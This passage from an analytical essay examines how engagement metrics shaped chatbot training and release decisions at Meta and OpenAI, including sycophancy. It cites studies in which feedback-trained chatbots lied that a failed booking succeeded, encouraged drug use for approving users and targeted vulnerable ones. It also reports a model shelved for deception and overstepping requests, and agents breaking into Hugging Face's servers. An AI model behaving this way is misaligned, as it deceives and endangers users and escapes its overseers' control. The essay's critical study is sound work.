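| 12 | +0.1% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) |
| 13 | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) |
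| 14 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) |
| 15 | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight improved on both measures. Their own figures are slightly less favourable because version 8's estimated breadth fell. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved on both by more than the margin of error. The gains are still large for a mature product, and some came from new features, such as letting characters decide when to add a picture.

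### Overfitting, safety and what Meta left unmeasured

Version 12 failed because the engineers had pushed its reward scores too far. On messages from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but on internal testers' messages the figure was only 43.7 per cent. The chatbot had learned to get high scores in ways that didn't satisfy people. The engineers decided that the figure for real users' messages should stay below 65 per cent and ideally near 60. They say later versions kept to this, although their results list 68.1 per cent for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth.

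The rule was sensible, but it was meant to protect engagement. The engineers knew version 12 had gone wrong because people used it less. If a version had flattered people successfully, they would have used it more, and the engineers might never have had that warning.

Meta checked safety separately. Automatic classifiers screened the characters, their replies and users' messages. A new model also had to pass automated tests and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Nie and colleagues report how often the characters refused harmless requests, but not how often they gave harmful replies. They also report no measure of sycophancy, emotional dependence or users' well-being.

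Some of the improvements they do report are hard to interpret without such measures. Positive replies rose from 47 to 63 per cent over the first eight versions, and replies free of moralising rose from 76 to 95 per cent between versions 4 and 11. Much of this was probably good for users, since people dislike needless lectures. But a chatbot that stopped telling people when they had treated someone badly might also score higher on both.

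The cycle can also pass on a habit that nobody rewards. In one experiment, the engineers removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages. Flattery in old chats might spread the same way, though the engineers didn't test that.

### Training Meta's assistant on heart reactions

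Meta has also trained its general assistant, Meta AI, on users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a reaction that correlated with users returning. Users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent. Users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, but that was enough for Meta to train a model to predict how likely a reply was to get one.

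The researchers then did what the character team later decided was too risky, and used the prediction as a reward in reinforcement learning. All their versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
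| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. People often give a heart when they end a chat, so the model had learned to associate farewells with hearts. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

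Rewarding a chatbot when users continue would probably have the opposite effect, because a question gives the user something to answer. So the choice of signal can determine whether the chatbot learns to end conversations or prolong them. Neither signal measures whether another question would help the user.

Optimizing for hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom like being refused, so the heart model gave low scores even to correct refusals, and the separate safety reward had to counteract this. Facebook's MSI metric had a similar flaw, because preventing a quarrel lowered the score.

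Han and colleagues also proposed using the heart model to decide on releases. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users actually gave. They therefore suggested that Meta could block any new model that would reduce hearts, provided it also checked helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. This resembles Zuckerberg's condition that a fix must not materially reduce MSI, but it is a proposal in a research paper, and there is no evidence that Meta adopted it. The researchers cite Facebook's recommendation software, which learns from clicks, as an example of the tradition they were following.

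### How sycophancy could double in ten releases

Choosing between finished versions can increase sycophancy even if the training data contain no user ratings. Suppose a company trains five candidates before each release. It measures engagement in an A/B test, and measures sycophancy as the share of test questions on which the chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. The current version does this 10 per cent of the time, and the candidates differ from it like this:

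| Candidate | Engagement | Sycophancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2% | +1 |
| B | +1% | −2 |
| C | 0% | +4 |
| D | −1% | −1 |
| E | −2% | −2 |

On average, the candidates are no more sycophantic than the current version. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.31, and the most sycophantic candidate, C, does not increase engagement. But the company always releases the most engaging candidate, A. Its 2 per cent gain is close to the average gain in breadth in Meta's eight tests.

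If the company has the same five changes to choose from at every later release, it will choose A each time. If it also refuses to release any version above 13 per cent sycophancy, it can choose A only three times. A fourth A would raise sycophancy to 14 per cent, so the company has to choose B instead. B lowers sycophancy to 11 per cent, and the company can then choose A again.

| Release | Engagement, no limit | Sycophancy, no limit | Engagement, with limit | Sycophancy, with limit |
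|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.0 | 10% | 100.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 12% | 104.0 | 12% |
| 4 | 108.2 | 14% | 107.2 | 11% |
| 6 | 112.6 | 16% | 111.5 | 13% |
| 8 | 117.2 | 18% | 114.9 | 12% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 20% | 118.3 | 11% |

Without a limit, sycophancy doubles, even though the company never picks a candidate for being sycophantic. With the limit, the company keeps about five-sixths of its engagement gain. But at releases 4, 7 and 10, someone has to reject a version that would have raised engagement by 2 per cent and choose one that raises it by 1 per cent. Facebook's managers faced a similar choice between the two strengths of "P(Bad for the World)".

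Real candidates would vary from release to release, and the most engaging one would sometimes be less sycophantic. If the two qualities have a roughly linear relationship, the average rise per release is:

rise = correlation × spread of sycophancy × winner's lead in engagement

The spread is the standard deviation of sycophancy among the candidates, and the lead is how many standard deviations the winner's engagement is above average. In the example, this gives 0.31 × 2.28 × 1.41 = 1 point. Testing more candidates tends to increase the winner's lead and therefore the rise in sycophancy. On average, choosing for engagement doesn't raise sycophancy if the correlation is zero, and reduces it if the correlation is negative.

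A company could miss this even if it tested for sycophancy at every release. If it asks each version a different random set of 1,000 questions, two equally sycophantic versions can easily differ by two points by chance. If staff checked only whether candidate A was significantly worse than the current version, a one-point rise would look like noise and candidate A would pass every time. A fixed limit on sycophancy works better because it stays the same when the current version gets worse.

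### Do people actually reward flattery?

The example depends on a positive correlation between sycophancy and engagement. Many researchers think human approval creates this correlation. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable failure when preference labels and short tests reward affirmation.

The evidence from preference data is weaker than that suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies. In data from Anthropic's paid annotators, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in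 Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap on Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of agreement, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points against. Chatbot Arena is closer to a thumbs-up button, since its voters are ordinary users choosing what they like. A developer's users may therefore judge flattery differently from annotators it has recruited to represent a range of values.

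Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) offer stronger counter-evidence in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the stage in which models learn from example answers, and before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

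This makes it unlikely that preference training is always the main source of sycophancy. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of those example answers, and none of the three models learned from live users. The release example also doesn't depend on where sycophancy comes from, because a company that chooses the most engaging version can select for any difference between candidates.

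Developers can also reward agreement by accident when they use a language model to judge replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, chatbots trained on criteria emphasising such values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than chatbots trained to favour the opposite. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

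### System prompts and memory

A developer can A/B test a system prompt instruction to be warm, or to end each reply with a question, and will know within a week whether people chatted more. The effect on accuracy may be harder to notice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which tested warmth through fine-tuning instead of prompts, reports that the fine-tuning raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

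Memory can have a similar effect. Some chatbots store facts about a user and place them before a new question. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user, followed by a message designed to elicit agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile describing the user.

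The increase in sycophancy with memory ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests developers can offer memory without making a chatbot much more sycophantic. The researchers didn't measure engagement. If memory also brings people back more often, an A/B test would show that benefit but not the added sycophancy, unless someone tested for it separately.

### What happens when approval is the only goal

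Researchers have also trained models to win approval from simulated people, which lets them study behaviour that would be unethical to test on real users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated characters, then trained them on the versions the audience preferred. After training, one model, Qwen, won about 57.5 per cent of social media contests against its untrained version. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, even though the researchers had instructed it to stay truthful.

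The other model, Llama, also became more popular on social media, but its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Both models got worse on every other harm the researchers measured. Training for approval often increased harm, but not always, so a developer would have to measure each kind of harm in each model.

Conversations give a chatbot more opportunity to adapt to the individual. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like task, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when that pleased the user. When only 2 per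 cent of users rewarded such advice, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else.

The researchers designed some of these simulated users to be more easily manipulated than most people, so the results don't show how often a real chatbot would behave like this. They do show a weakness of a fixed limit on sycophancy, which can only restrict what the company measures. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard sycophancy tests, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared.

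Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75 per cent of it, did little to stop the harmful advice. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

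## Which of Facebook's organisational dynamics appear at AI developers?

Whatever training method a company uses, people decide which signals to reward and which version to release. At Facebook, seven organisational features pushed such decisions towards engagement, and none required anyone to want harm. A feature counts as documented at an AI developer if written records or several people with direct knowledge describe it, as plausible if the known facts fit it but have another reasonable explanation, and as unsupported otherwise.

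Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Their accounts have the same weakness as the anonymous accounts of Facebook, because readers can't inspect the memos and test results.

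### Usage figures arrive in days, evidence of harm in months

If a test shows within a week that a change makes people come back more often, but the harm takes months to develop, the company will usually launch the change before the harm appears. Facebook logged every session but had to learn from interviews that political parties had become nastier.

OpenAI started measuring usage closely in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

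OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show this, but the figure also rises when a man returns every night because the chatbot has convinced him that he lives in a simulation.

OpenAI had no equally fast way to detect harm. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders learned of a problem from emails in which users described incredible conversations with a chatbot that they said understood them in a way no person ever had.

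That same month, the company published its first study of users' emotional well-being, conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study had begun the previous autumn, after early testers of a new voice feature told the chatbot they would miss it. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

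Rare harms are also hard to detect in an A/B test. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. If the company compared two chatbots on 10,000 users each, about seven people in the control group would show such signs. If the new chatbot raised that number by half, the expected difference would be three or four people, which chance alone often produces. The same test would clearly detect a rise from 50 to 53 per cent in the share of users who return the next day.

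This first dynamic is documented at OpenAI up to the middle of 2025. The company has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI published baseline tests of emotional reliance and mental health, and said that work with more than 170 clinicians and other experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed mental health tests with simulated users. OpenAI can use these tests to find out quickly how a model replies to someone in distress, but not how that person is doing six months later.

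### The protection has to prove itself

Zuckerberg would not extend the cut in downstream MSI if it materially reduced MSI, so the staff proposing the fix had to show that it would barely reduce MSI. A company can also put the burden of proof on people who propose a protection by requiring stronger evidence of harm from them than the evidence of benefit it requires to launch a feature.

Something similar happened when the MIT study led safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The suggestion lapsed for months, until OpenAI took it up after reports of severe effects on some users.

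The sceptics were right that the link between heavy use and poor outcomes didn't prove that the chatbot caused them, since people who are already lonely may chat more. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and withdraw, and OpenAI could have tested one while the argument about the study went on. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its process for releasing models. It could therefore release a change that made people more reliant on ChatGPT without having to test for that effect, even though the reminder had to wait for better evidence.

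The unequal burden is documented in this case, but nobody has reported that OpenAI delayed the reminder because it would make people chat less. The researchers' own hesitation resembles that of the Facebook team that weakened its "P(Bad for the World)" demotion before any executive had refused the stronger version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. A reminder might have helped some of them, but it is impossible to know.

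### One team owns the number, another owns the harm

At Facebook, product teams had to raise goal metrics, while integrity teams proposed changes to products they didn't run. This division is common and has advantages, since people who look for harm are probably more honest about it if their bonuses don't depend on growth. It becomes a problem when those people can only give advice.

OpenAI divided the work similarly. Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, ran the product. A team called Model Behavior was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and Johannes Heidecke led safety systems. The safety researchers who wanted the break reminder had to persuade the product team to build it.

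Safety staff did have a veto over some risks. OpenAI explains in its May 2025 account that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests of hallucination and deception were used more to track progress, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. The company therefore had a formal way to block a model that might help someone build a weapon, but no formal way to block a model for telling a user to stop taking advice from their family.

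In October 2025 Turley gave staff a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Nobody has reported a matching OpenAI target for reducing delusional conversations. Meta's CharacterFlywheel project likewise had engagement as its declared goal and ran its safety checks separately. The division of responsibility is therefore documented at both companies. It is less clear whether it changed many decisions, because only one has been described in detail by people on both sides.

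### Test results beat a tester's unease

That decision concerned an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers had made many candidates and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it on 25 April, users complained at once, and by that Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. OpenAI went back to the March version, GG, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, even though GG was also among the updates Altman had called too sycophantic.

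OpenAI agrees that favourable test results outweighed the testers' doubts, and calls the launch "the wrong call". It says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. On either account, the evidence for this dynamic is stronger than at Facebook, where no executive explained why Peretti's email and the memo on outrage failed to change the ranking. OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against it was qualitative.

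The company has kept part of that promise. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had already described the model as state of the art in several kinds of work, so it gave up something by cancelling it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

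Astra was an easier case than HH, though, because the people who wanted to stop it could point to its poor scores on alignment tests. The harder part of the promise applies to a chatbot that users love but a few experienced testers find creepy. OpenAI has not publicly described blocking one, though it may have done so without outsiders knowing.

### Pressure from rivals loosens limits

In 2018 Facebook brought recommended video back to News Feed in India within months of demoting it, because daily use was falling. A limit that seemed acceptable while usage was growing starts to look like a reason for the decline once usage falls.

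Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that contained the 5 per cent goal. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. Customers could choose a personality such as "quirky" or "friendly", and verified adults would later be able to have erotic conversations.

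Altman raised the alarm again in December, declaring a "code red" over Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that his memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals included one-click feedback, rather than evaluations by professionals. Relying on such feedback had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but had also significantly increased engagement on the dashboards that tracked daily users. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects and could now have the benefits.

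*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a set of reading notes by ziyunli, contains further passages from the Journal's article. OpenAI's staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so the engineers kept using the choices in later updates. Some staff had warned, however, that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

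Much as at Facebook, staff warned about a training signal, the signal raised usage, and the company kept using it. The memo also set a target that could encourage flattery. According to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters there tended to prefer responses that agreed with their invalid moral claims.

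These events can be read more charitably. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the December memo asked for better speed, reliability and personalisation, and the first two make a chatbot more useful to anyone. Altman also put other projects on hold, including advertising, and he did not ask anyone to remove a safeguard. In October he had justified the looser rules by saying that the safeguards had improved, and the timing alone can't show that competition was the real reason.

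It is documented that competition led OpenAI's executives to demand more usage and heavier use of people's preferences in training, but only plausible that it led them to relax a safety limit. Competition can also have the opposite effect. In March 2026 OpenAI put its erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (AFP, 2026) partly attributes the decision to the company's wish to drop peripheral projects while it defended its lead.

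### The chief executive settles the dispute

When a safety team and a product team disagree and neither can overrule the other, someone senior to both decides. If that person is also responsible for growth, their priorities matter more than any written policy. At Facebook, Zuckerberg decided how far to cut downstream MSI and whether Instagram should keep its beauty filters.

Zuckerberg seems to have had the same role when Meta set limits for its companion chatbots. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its child safety case against the company. Safety staff had objected to chatbots built for romantic companionship. In March 2024 an employee wrote that they had pushed hard for parental controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Other messages suggest he wanted to block explicit conversations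 with younger teenagers but preferred looser rules overall than staff had proposed. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking.

None of the messages Reuters described came from Zuckerberg. They are weaker evidence than Stepanov's memo, because she was reporting an answer to her own proposals, while this employee was repeating what another group said Zuckerberg had decided. A manager might cite the boss to end an argument. The messages also don't show that Zuckerberg refused the controls in order to protect engagement.

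Zuckerberg did not write all the rules. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document on chatbot behaviour allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children, and that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Several departments had a chance to object to a rule that hardly anyone outside the company would defend, but it stayed in the document. This is perhaps more worrying than one man overruling his safety staff.

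At OpenAI, Altman has set the direction in public. He announced the plan for erotica himself and told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He also wrote the memo on user signals. But nobody has reported that he personally decided between the testers and the A/B results for HH, and he didn't get his way on erotica, at least for now. The dynamic is plausible at OpenAI and fairly well documented at Meta, though there is some doubt about the exact words and motives at Meta.

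### Staff who object leave or lose their jobs

Facebook disbanded its Civic Integrity team after the 2020 election, and Haugen left the following spring. When people who raise objections leave, fewer remain to object in the next dispute, and those who stay may conclude that silence is safer. Establishing this pattern at an AI company requires some evidence that critics' objections led to their departures. A list of critics who left isn't enough, because staff who never objected also leave.

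The OpenAI dispute most closely related to engagement involved Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, who opposed the erotic "adult mode". OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to TechSpot's summary of the Journal's reporting. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI dropped the feature two months after dismissing her.

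In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

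OpenAI made this statement after the researchers posted a letter to its safety oversight groups, describing how they lost their jobs and what worried them about AI. Korbak wrote elsewhere that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that the company had brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

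Both sides could be partly right. A company may have a real rule about confidential information and enforce it more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI has not said how it treated other employees who shared similar material, so outsiders can't test this. The case is relevant to whether OpenAI staff can safely object. But because the three worked on monitoring and rogue agents, not on how much people use ChatGPT, it is not evidence that the company removes people for threatening engagement.

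Other departures are harder still to interpret. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, has moved to its rival Anthropic, according to Dataconomy. She may have been unhappy, or she may have had a better offer. Several people responsible for users' safety have left OpenAI, including two, described above, who left in open dispute with the company. It is plausible that they left because they objected, but the evidence doesn't show, except perhaps in Beiermeister's case, that they left because acting on their objections would have reduced use of OpenAI's products.

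About 630 former Meta employees worked at OpenAI in October 2025, roughly a fifth of its staff, according to a count by The Information. Parmy Olson cites the count in a Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, and treats it as a clue to OpenAI's intentions because Meta "wrote the book" on optimising for engagement.

Such a large group could bring habits from Meta, including which dashboards to build and what counts as a successful test. But Turley, who started tracking usage in 2023, didn't come from Meta. Former Meta employees also include many of the people who fought for protections there. Beiermeister worked at Meta before she opposed adult mode at OpenAI. Fidji Simo, who supported disabling Instagram's beauty filters, joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its applications business. The figure shows that many people at OpenAI know Facebook's methods, including some who know what went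 wrong.

### When developers accepted a cost

OpenAI turned away risky usage before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's language model to create artificial companions. Many customers fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model and found that it sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. Others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. OpenAI lost a customer, but it had no mass-market chatbot whose daily user numbers it needed to protect.

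A better-known example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from people who had grown attached to it. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made it feel real. The decision took some resolve, because these users were very unhappy and very public about it, but it put little daily use at risk. OpenAI said 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Even if all of them had given up ChatGPT for good, daily use would have fallen by a fiftieth of the increase Turley had asked for in October.

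OpenAI gave up more, at least in potential growth, when it halted adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and that one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age check also mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, which could have let in around 12 million of OpenAI's 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research, which puts the burden of proof on the feature's supporters rather than its critics.

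The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes two delays before the company gave in to objections and shelved the feature. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date. OpenAI heeded the qualitative warnings this time, but it also faced a failing age check and investors worried about its reputation. Neither of these pressures was present when the Model Behavior team objected to HH.

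Restricting minors could reduce usage far more, because it could affect 100 million people, about a ninth of the 900 million who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says families have responded well. OpenAI later launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens. Meta went further in January 2026, when it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

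A restriction reduces usage, and protects anyone, only if it works. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas during extensive testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Some of the guardrails OpenAI had described were not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Poor engineering is a more likely explanation than a secret wish to keep teenagers chatting, but the result is a little like Instagram's hidden like counts, which Facebook released in a form that few people would use.

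GPT-5 is the most informative of these cases because OpenAI replaced a model people loved with a safer one for everybody at once. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory compared the two models with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. When users complained, OpenAI kept the safer model, then offered them warmer personalities and set its staff a target for winning back daily use. Facebook's managers tended to weaken a protection before launching it, whereas OpenAI launched this one without weakening it and tried to recover the lost engagement afterwards.

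## Does protecting users cost engagement in the long run?

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's managers worried that a safer chatbot was losing them users. Several people who have worked on social media would reply that such losses are temporary, because people eventually abandon a product that harms them. If so, protecting users and keeping them engaged don't conflict in the long run. A Facebook employee made this argument when telling trainees that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them, and some of Facebook's critics make it too.

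### The argument for patience

Haugen told British parliamentarians that colleagues saw safety as "a cost centre, not a growth centre", which she called very short-term thinking. According to the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), she said Facebook's own research had found that people who had worse experiences with harmful content were less likely to stay. She therefore thought regulation might help the company grow. In the same session she complained that Facebook wouldn't give up even half a percentage point of growth for safety. Both claims can be true if the growth Facebook refused to give up was short-term.

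Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, told WIRED that a social media company should try to maximise engagement one, five or ten years from now, not tomorrow. His model was The New York Times, which he said grew enormously in the early 1900s by earning readers' trust while rivals had boys shouting sensational headlines on street corners. Facebook (2021) described its own aims similarly in written answers to the US Senate, saying it had designed its goals and incentives to build "the best app over the long term". It was responding to a question that cited a claim that its teams' goals relied on sessions and growth in weekly users, which are much shorter-term measures.

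An invented example shows how a patient company and an impatient one could read the same chatbot differently. A flattering version makes each user 2 per cent more active, but 2.2 per cent of its users leave for good every month, compared with 2 per cent for a plainer version. If both start with the same number of users and nobody new joins, the flattering version's total activity relative to the plainer one is 1.02 × (0.978 / 0.980)^months:

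| Months after launch | Activity relative to the plainer version |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0% |
| 1 | +1.8% |
| 6 | +0.8% |
| 12 | −0.5% |
| 24 | −2.9% |

The flattering version falls behind shortly before the tenth month. Facebook's product teams set their goals every six months, and hitting them counted heavily towards managers' ratings and pay, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Still Prioritizing Scale Over Safety*. A team on that schedule would get credit for the flattering version and might be working on something else by the time it started to lose users. A Facebook spokesperson responded that the company also rewarded long-term work, such as virtual reality.

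Sahar Massachi, who founded the Integrity Institute with Allen to share what integrity workers have learned, is less hopeful. He compares product development to climbing a hill. Engineers adjust a setting, check whether growth went up, and keep the change if it did. After years of this, the product is near the top, so almost any change made for another reason, such as protecting users, lowers growth. Other teams can then raise their own numbers by undoing the protection, often without knowing it.

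Allen and Massachi could both be right, because engineers optimise for what their tests can measure, and the settings that maximise use over two weeks may not maximise it over two years. Massachi's picture of a hill is also encouraging in one respect. A smooth hill is almost flat near the top, so even on his account the first modest protections should reduce growth only slightly, and later ones by increasing amounts. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the top, a protection that reduces growth by 0.1 per cent would reduce it by 0.9 per cent if made three times as strong.

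### What longer experiments found

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best collection of evidence on this question. It grew out of a day-long workshop of 18 people from seven platforms and several research institutions, who generally believed that ranking partly by quality makes people more likely to keep using a platform. Two published examples support this belief.

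Facebook randomly assigned some users to a "minimal integrity holdout", whose feeds used fewer of the ranking terms that push down low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a faster reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the group without the change.

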